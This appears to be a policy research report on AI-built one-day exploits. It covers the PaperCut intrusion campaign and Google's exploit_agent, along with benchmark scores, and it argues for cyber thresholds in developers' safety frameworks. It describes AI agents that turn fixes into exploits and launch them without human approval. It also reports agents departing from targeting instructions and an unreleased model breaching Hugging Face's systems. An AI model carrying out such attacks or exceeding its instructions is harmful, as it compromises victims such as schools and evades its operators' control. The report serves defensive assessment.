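The campaign's most quoted figure is 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds. This speed came mainly from ordinary automation. The attacker's program could work on 200 targets at once, and Blackpoint Cyber describes it as a conventional script that did the same thing each time. AI mattered more between runs, when the work was to find out why attacks had failed, change the code and decide which targets to try again.

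Many attacks failed at first. On 1 September, the attacker fed 517 targets into the program, and a summary from the same day lists 291 failures. If those failures came from that run, the attack fully succeeded on 44% of targets. In 60 of the failures, the exploit worked but a later step failed, which would put the exploit's success rate at about 55%. The project then sorted the failures by cause and retried them in smaller groups. A test that scores one attempt on a clean copy of the software would not measure this ability to diagnose failures and try again.

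GreyNoise counted how far the attacker got on the 440 servers:

| Result | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Collected secrets from the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained administrator control of the whole network | 12 | 3% |

The 97% of cases in which the attacker did not gain control cannot all be counted as AI failures at the last step, because the attacker left many victims alone for days. When GreyNoise last looked, the attacker had gained control in 12 cases, taking between five and 144 minutes in each. With hundreds of victims to choose from, the attacker's own attention may have become the limit. A web application firewall also stopped at least one attack, and security software on some victims' machines blocked the attacker's tools.

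The campaign's eventual harm is unknown. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. Nearly half of the victims, 204, were in education, probably because so many schools and universities use PaperCut.

A person ran the campaign but may not have fully controlled it. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, yet 20 of the 440 victims were in those countries. GreyNoise interprets this as agents departing from their instructions. But the files that Blackpoint Cyber recovered show that the list changed during the campaign, and that a late instruction excluded Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe from new target lists. Sixteen of the 20 victims were in those four countries and may have been attacked before that instruction.

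### exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google's GTIG described exploit_agent, a system with less human involvement, which it found on a server that the operator had left open to the internet. The system is connected to several language models, some of them running on the operator's own machines. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a fix to find the flaw, then writes an exploit and launches it without human approval. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation in this way. "Discovery" here means working out what a fix repaired, so these are one-day attacks.

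The server also held data stolen from victims, and other records suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV points out that Google has not disclosed how many victims there were, who they were or who ran the system, and has not shown that any exploit written by exploit_agent led to the stolen data. The operator could also have stolen the data by guessing passwords, because the server held scripts for doing so. According to Help Net Security, a comment in one of the server's configuration files described the AI access as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may have been testing the system.

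GTIG analyst Kelli Vanderlee went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, describing the case as the first in which an attacker used language models to automate everything from finding the flaw to gaining "unauthorised access to organisations". She may well be relying on evidence that Google has not published. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system "set up" to go from a fix to an attempted break-in, which fits the public evidence better. Coverage of Google's report includes no success rate or time from fix to attack, so nobody can compare exploit_agent with the models in reproduction tests.

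Google's statements about how far attackers have got can seem contradictory. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. In early November, iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that a GTIG researcher still saw no evidence of hacking without human involvement. Later that month, Google announced exploit_agent in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a short post that also promotes its security products. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the next three to six months.

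These statements are compatible if they refer to different parts of an attack. exploit_agent automates the work from the fix to the first break-in. Google does not claim that exploit_agent also automates choosing what to steal or moving through a victim's network.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, analysed another AI agent that chose which flaws to target. It looked through ten product families and searched GitHub for popular proofs of concept, then settled on seven vulnerabilities. Unit 42 considers this a working autonomous attack capability, although the campaign had little impact. Because the agent started from other people's published code, the case is weaker evidence than exploit_agent on whether AI relieves a shortage of exploits.

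### The PHP flaws

The official fix for the two PHP flaws came out on 21 October 2026. By then, according to Hindustan Times, somebody had already published a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code. As with Dirty Frag, anyone could study the fix while most owners had no official version to install. This left those owners in much the same position as a zero-day would. The video was a demonstration, so it doesn't establish that criminals attacked any real website before the official fix.

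AI had helped to find the flaws, and it probably also wrote many of the hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared after the fix and did not work. These failures are a reason for caution about premise 4, that AI models turn fixes into working exploits quickly and cheaply. Producing something that looks like an exploit now costs almost nothing, but an attacker still needs to test it. The PaperCut attacker had a lab for testing. People who posted untested code left that work to defenders, who had to check each supposed exploit while also watching for real ones.

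Nobody has published how many of the attempts worked, so the PHP case can't provide a success rate. One working exploit among several hundred failures would have been enough for attackers if they could identify it.

### How common AI-run attacks are

Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked. In the documented cases, according to Help Net Security, people still chose the targets and goals, while AI helped make and carry out tactical decisions. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, says company boards confuse a real explosion in AI-driven discovery of flaws with an explosion in exploitation, which "hasn't materialized".

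The 8% is a share of reports, so a report on a campaign with 395 victims counts the same as a report on a single break-in. The quarter also ended before the PHP fix and before Google published its account of exploit_agent. Mandiant's March 2026 judgment that breaches were not the direct result of AI covers 2025, so it does not conflict with the PaperCut campaign eight months after that year ended.

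John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, believes that every attacker now uses AI "in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. He and Rapid7 give very different impressions but may both be right, because an attacker who uses a chatbot to translate an email would fit his description without making AI an operational part of the attack.

Attacks run by AI agents appear to be increasing rapidly. The security company CrowdStrike saw about 45 in September and 126 in October, with a few days of the month left, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). One reason is ARTEX, a free attack framework that connects to commercial language models and became available in July. A China-linked group used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike estimated that about 140 of them were compromised, but confirmed further activity inside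 only nine. The October figure must be a count of something other than individual targets, since this campaign alone had more than 200.

Few of these attacks clearly involved an exploit that AI had built from a fix. In one ARTEX intrusion described in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the operator supplied access keys from data taken in 2022. In another campaign, which the security company Kaspersky investigated, the attackers broke in by hand and brought in an AI agent about two weeks later. The agent took three to four days to gain control of the network's administrator accounts. These cases are good evidence that AI can take over steps that follow an exploit, but they should not count as one-day attacks.

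AI-run attacks can also be expensive. According to Help Net Security, GTIG calls the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. Criminal resellers offer stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the intrusion would have cost between $140 and $35,000, not counting the models' output.

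All these counts depend on investigators noticing the AI, and in the PaperCut and exploit_agent cases the attackers made that easier by leaving their files on open servers. Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented in the evidence, and the true share of attacks that use AI could be well above 8%. Groups that hide their tools well may also be using AI more effectively than any known case suggests.

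### What the cases add to the argument

The cases most clearly support premise 2, that a fix helps attackers find the flaw. The PaperCut attacker compared versions of the software, and somebody built exploit_agent to do the same continuously. The PaperCut case also supports premise 4 for web applications, although the attacker's costs are unknown and an existing exploit may have helped. None of the cases shows attackers using AI to build browser or operating system exploits like those Mythos Preview built in Anthropic's tests.

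Premise 1 also has some support, because at least 440 PaperCut servers were still vulnerable four or more days after an emergency patch. Neither security company reports how many servers had the patch by then, so the share of owners who were slow to install it is unknown. Some systems can't be patched at all. The refrigeration company Danfoss told Hindustan Times that most of its controllers that failed in October attacks on French supermarkets were older models that no longer received fixes.

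Testing premise 5, that owners are not patching correspondingly faster, requires data on patching over time, which these cases don't provide. India's cybersecurity agency has asked organisations to fix exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible, but this request doesn't show that they do.

The cases can't establish premise 3, that exploits used to be slow and difficult to build, because they include no comparison with attackers who lacked AI. If anything, PaperCut is a poor example of exploits being scarce, since some attackers had one before the patch, researchers built others within a day, and a free module followed.

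That leaves the sixth premise, that a lack of exploits was holding some attackers back. The PaperCut attacker was already a criminal, who had been attacking products from several other companies since July and had used the list of countries to avoid in earlier campaigns. AI may have let this person attack PaperCut sooner, or attack more victims at once, but they might have done much of this with the Metasploit module a few days later.

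ARTEX provides a hint that AI also enables new people to carry out attacks. The FBI believes it enables attackers with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex campaigns, and CrowdStrike thinks a lone individual was probably behind a series of ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. But a tool that helps a novice use stolen passwords doesn't show that exploits were scarce. Better evidence would be a series of attacks on a product for which nobody else had an exploit. exploit_agent may have carried out such attacks, and Google could help settle this by naming the applications exploit_agent broke into and the dates of the attacks.

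## What assessments should conclude from reproduction scores

We have no usable success rates for the attacks of 2026, so assessors judging a model before its release have to rely mainly on tests. They can treat the same reproduction score as a proxy for zero-day discovery, a general gauge of cyber skill, or a direct measure of how fast disclosures become attacks.

| Use | What it assumes | Main weakness |
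|---|---|---|
| Proxy for discovery | Models that exploit known flaws well also find unknown ones | Few models have results on both |
| General gauge | Skill at exploiting flaws goes along with skill at the rest of an attack | The skills can differ widely, and easy tests stop separating models |
| Direct measure | The test resembles what an attacker does after a fix appears | Unrealistic inputs, old flaws, or a pass mark that stops at a crash |

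### What each use assumes

The evidence for using reproduction scores as a proxy for zero-day ability began with two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, in Wang and colleagues' CyberGym study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a little more. It reports that Astra, released in September 2026, beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at exploiting known flaws and solved ten of 22 challenges that nearly all involved zero-days, while Sol solved one. But successive models from one company tend to improve at almost everything, so two abilities can rise together even if neither predicts the other well. Astra also had a perfect score on one test of known flaws and still failed 12 of the 22 challenges.

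Bayes' rule shows how far a high score should change an assessor's mind:

odds after the test = odds before × P(high score | good at discovery) ÷ P(high score | poor at discovery).

Suppose an assessor gives a model a 20% chance of being good at discovering vulnerabilities, and 95% of models that are good at discovery score highly on reproduction. If only 20% of other models score highly, a high score raises the chance to 54%. If 80% of them do, it raises the chance to only 23%. These invented numbers show why a high score becomes weaker evidence of discovery ability as reproduction gets easier for every model. A low score is still informative, and in the second example it would cut the chance from 20% to about 6%, provided that refusals or a broken test setup did not cause the failures.

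A reproduction score can also mislead when used as a general gauge of cyber capability. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra for OpenAI, measured average success rates of 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, 100% in simulated network attacks, and 52% in evading detection. An assessor who saw only the exploitation results would have overestimated how well Astra could stay hidden. A score also becomes less informative as models approach the maximum. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench, one of the tests it had used to judge whether models reached its High level for cyber, because recent models had saturated it. A reproduction score is still an easy way to compare two versions of a model, but simulations like the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network intrusion are better for assessing whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

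Using a reproduction score to measure how well a model exploits disclosed vulnerabilities requires no assumption about whether it can discover unknown ones, because the model does the same task as an attacker who works from a published fix. It does assume that the model receives what is public on the day of disclosure, that the flaws are new to it and of a kind that attackers want, and that a pass requires a working exploit. Testers can meet all of these conditions by improving the test. To validate the score as a proxy for discovery, they would need results on both abilities from many different models.

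The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies write out specific attack scenarios and look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. The direct use also fits this advice, because the bottleneck to test for one-day attacks is turning a fix into an exploit.

### Cyber thresholds in the developers' frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyber capability. Models that reach High need strong safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

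OpenAI defines its Critical level mainly by zero-days. A model reaches it if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems with no human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. A novel strategy could include a one-day exploit, but skill at one-day exploitation alone would not meet either criterion.

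The definition of High could more easily cover a model that only exploits disclosed flaws. It applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Read strictly, the second condition excludes a model that discovers nothing. But the word "including" makes both conditions examples, so removing some other bottleneck should also count, and writing exploits was one. The harm OpenAI associates with High is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which describes the one-day threat well.

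A later OpenAI post on cyber resilience describes High more narrowly, as the ability to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to assist meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. By that description, a model could turn every published fix into an exploit and still not reach High. Two assessors using different texts could therefore disagree about whether the same model reaches High.

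The best argument for leaving one-days out of such thresholds is that the harm they cause may not be severe enough. OpenAI's framework concerns severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing known about the PaperCut campaign comes close to that. A rise in ordinary break-ins could be costly for schools and small companies without meeting the definition. The most likely route to severe harm is an attack that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a self-spreading exploit against a widely deployed system among its catastrophic scenarios, and an attacker could build one from a fix.

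OpenAI's framework tracks only "net new" risks, but one-day attacks could qualify even though they are an old problem. The framework counts an outcome as new if people could not have achieved it without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", and gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. A criminal with no specialist training who could produce Windows exploits for about $2,000 each in model fees would meet that definition.

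According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and Astra had shown signs of reaching Critical. In September, OpenAI still assessed Astra under the 2025 definition of Critical. The new version could settle whether one-day exploitation counts towards High.

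Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its cyber domain covers models that assist with developing, preparing or executing an attack, which is broad enough to include the exploitation of one-days. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI research and misalignment, but not cyber.

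This omission matters because Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's levels. A model that made one-day break-ins more common but stayed below the critical level for cyber would need no additional safeguards. Google writes that it may add levels for other risks, and fast exploitation of disclosed flaws would be a good candidate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for external review. Its August 2026 risk report assesses four threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. Cyberattacks have no formal rating, so no reproduction score could cross a threshold for them, even though Anthropic's researchers produced the most detailed evidence of AI-built one-day exploits.

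### How OpenAI used known-flaw tests on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra because of early results, according to its paper *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had placed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The tests that followed covered both known and unknown flaws.

One was ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-5.5 had built no complete exploit in their main comparison, and Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and scored it as follows:

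credit for a flaw = 1 if any attempt runs the attacker's code; otherwise the number of steps completed ÷ 16.

The final score is the average across the 41 flaws. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra ran its own code at least once on every task, though it could have failed four of the five attempts at each. It does not mean that Astra exploited every assigned flaw, because in one task it failed with the assigned flaw and gained control through a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI concluded that contamination may have inflated the score.

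OpenAI then assembled 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol on this set and used far fewer output tokens. Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. Any success that depended on a zero-day belongs in a separate count, because an attacker who had only the fix would not have known about the zero-day.

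The new set greatly reduces the chance that Astra was repeating a memorized exploit, although OpenAI dated the flaws by when they were disclosed, and some fixes may have been public before then. The set is also so small that even a model that exploited all 20 flaws could fail on about 14% of similar ones.

OpenAI's experts tested zero-day discovery separately. They supervised Astra for safety but gave it no technical hints. Astra was tested on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the protections in the public release. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. On an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

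Irregular's results support a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI used the known-flaw scores as a general measure and had direct evidence for its conclusion about zero-days. That is a sound way to decide whether a model is at Critical, but it leaves the one-day threat largely unassessed. In the system card, OpenAI writes that its safeguards must stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. That goal does not cover someone who asks for an exploit based on last week's fix for a school's print server, though Astra may well refuse the request anyway.

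### Four combinations of reproduction and discovery

An assessor who measures both reproduction and discovery can match the response to the threat. In the table below, high reproduction means a model builds working exploits from new fixes quickly and cheaply enough to help attackers. High discovery means it finds unknown flaws in widely used software, whether or not it can build working exploits for them.

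| Reproduction | Discovery | Main threat | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Help with other steps of an attack, such as phishing or using stolen passwords | Ordinary monitoring; new tests when the model or its tools improve |
| High | Low | Fast attacks on owners who have not installed a fix | Faster patching and shielding; limits on exploit-building |
| Low | High | Unknown flaws that skilled attackers can finish exploiting by hand | Early access for maintainers; staff to check and fix what the model finds |
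| High | High | Both, with each new fix feeding further attacks | Strict access controls, plus a plan for getting fixes installed |

Low scores on both tests justify less concern than the other results do, but only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, longer runs or different software around the model could reveal more ability.

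A threshold based on zero-days would miss a model that scores high on reproduction and low on discovery. The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested had this profile on a small scale. Giving defenders such a model to search for unknown flaws would achieve little, because it is bad at finding them. The effort has to go into reducing the risk from the patch gap instead. Software makers can publish the source code of a fix closer to the day users can install it, and owners can shorten the stages of their rollouts. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the vendor can change. Owners of such equipment need ways to isolate it when a fix comes out. AI companies can also watch for customers who submit fresh fixes and ask for exploits.

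A low reproduction score is not enough to rule out useful discovery, even though finding a flaw looks harder than reproducing one. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 reproduced only 22% of a sample of known flaws but found 22 confirmed zero-days across 431 projects. In a reproduction test, the model has to work on an assigned flaw, whereas a model that searches hundreds of programs can succeed on whichever flaws are easy. Those finds were crashes, so they would most help attackers who could already write exploits.

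Astra can both find flaws and reproduce them. OpenAI first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. This restricts who can attack with the model, but it doesn't help system owners to patch. If defenders use Astra to find hundreds of flaws, the fixes will be public, and attackers can study them with any other model that is good at reproduction. A developer that gives defenders early access should ask them how quickly users will receive the fixes, and whether software makers can release them in an order that system owners can keep up with.

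### A proposed minimum report

Published tests leave out different details, which makes their scores hard to compare or to convert into estimates of risk. The table below is this report's proposal for what a developer should publish with any reproduction score.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model received, including whether the testers identified the fix, supplied a running target or allowed internet access |
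| Dates | When each fix and each advisory became public, next to the model's training cutoff |
| Time and cost | Share of flaws with a working exploit within an hour, a day and a week; total cost, including failed runs and preparation |
| Reliability | Successes per flaw over repeated trials, and how often the finished exploits work |
| Human baseline | Results for specialists who had the same inputs and no AI help |
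| Renewal | When the testers assembled the set, how many flaws are new, and how an older model does on the same set |

Anthropic's Windows test already covers inputs, dates and cost, but it has no human baseline. Xiao and colleagues rely on Mandiant's older analysis of other flaws for a sense of how long people used to take.

The baseline is worth the expense because the added harm depends on the difference between attackers with and without the model. OpenAI already collects baselines in biology. For one laboratory troubleshooting test in the Astra system card, it recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and compared the model with the 80th percentile of their scores. For the known-flaw tests in the same card, it compares Astra with earlier models. That comparison shows that Astra is better than Sol, but not how much time it would save a specialist or whether it would let a novice do work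 that previously required a specialist.

A useful human baseline need not be huge. If three specialists each tried ten flaws, with a limit of 40 hours per flaw, the work would take at most 1,200 hours. Some attempts would reach the limit, and the developer could report them as unfinished, as it would a model's failed runs. The human times for a given flaw don't depend on the model being tested, so several developers could share the results.

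Renewing the test is also practical. At the pace Zhu and colleagues worked on CVE-Bench, preparing a new set of 20 flaws would take roughly 100 to 480 hours. A system card OpenAI published on 3 September included flaws disclosed as late as August. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last, so assessors should also test an older model. If its score drops from one set to the next under the same conditions, the new flaws are probably harder, or the model had seen some of the old ones in training.

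Developers should not publish the exploits, and they can hold back results for individual flaws until most owners have patched. An assessor can reach a limited conclusion from the totals, such as what share of new fixes of a certain kind the AI model turns into exploits within a day and how much each exploit costs. Those figures can then be entered into the exposure model.

### Objections to a one-day threshold

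A developer could use such a report to set a one-day threshold. Under one possible version, a model would reach the threshold by building working exploits for a substantial share of newly fixed vulnerabilities before most owners patch, without a specialist's help and at a price a small criminal group could pay.

**Defenders need the same skill.** Security teams reconstruct flaws from fixes to write detection rules, check whether a patch works, and decide what to install first. A threshold that led developers to block all such work would hurt the people it was meant to protect. But crossing a threshold can lead to controlled access instead of a ban, as with Daybreak Blue. Many defensive tasks need only a proof of concept, and models differ most in whether they can turn a crash into a working exploit. Developers could therefore keep help with proofs of concept widely available and restrict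 help with working exploits.

That compromise has drawbacks. A crashing input gives an attacker a head start, and some defenders need a full exploit to show that a flaw rated as minor is serious. Small organisations may also struggle to get approved access. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate defensive work at first. The objection is a good reason to design the response carefully, but it doesn't reduce the danger or make the measurement less useful.

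**Open models may already be able to build one-day exploits.** If anyone can download such a model, restricting another model with the same ability achieves less. Google argues in its framework that a release is likely to add little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards.

Whether open models are similarly capable depends on the target. Open models were good enough for the break-ins in the PaperCut campaign and for some ExploitGym tasks, but the open-weight Kimi K3 built no exploits from CyberBinGym's compiled programs. An assessor should therefore give the best open model the same test and compare results separately for each kind of software.

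Comparing each new model only with current models can also hide a large cumulative increase. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that exploits eight percentage points more new flaws than the best public model before it. Each release looks like a small step, but together they add 40 points. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, would show the whole increase. Developers should report both figures, because the comparison with current models helps in deciding whether to restrict one more release, while the fixed baseline helps show how urgently owners need to patch faster.

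**Fixed test sets saturate.** This is a serious problem for ranking models, and it is why OpenAI dropped CVE-Bench. When the aim is to measure the threat directly, saturation on newly disclosed flaws is an important result, because it means the model can exploit nearly all flaws of that kind. Saturation on old flaws is harder to interpret, because the model may remember them.

New material does not guarantee a hard test. SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what compiled programs do, uses 19 privately developed programs so that models can't have seen them in training. Astra still solved 99.2% of its 262 challenges when it had four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for Sol. Time and cost can still distinguish models after pass rates reach their ceiling, because a model that exploits every flaw in a set for $20 per flaw is more dangerous than one that does so for $2,000 per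 flaw.

The threshold could catch models that people already use, especially if the developer sets it carelessly. For example, a threshold of exploiting most of a small set of described flaws would have caught GPT-4 in 2024, though few people would now regard GPT-4 as a major source of one-day attacks. Requiring fresh flaws, a working exploit and a realistic price would avoid that result.

If a released model still crosses the line, the developer should report it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add monitoring or restrict exploit-building at any time. It can't recall a model that people have downloaded, but it can warn software makers and system owners that fixes now need to reach users sooner. At High, little might change in practice for OpenAI, because it has applied High cyber safeguards to some of its models since February 2026. More would change for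 a company with no cyber level below the most severe one, which would have to decide for the first time what safeguards a model good at exploiting one-days should have.
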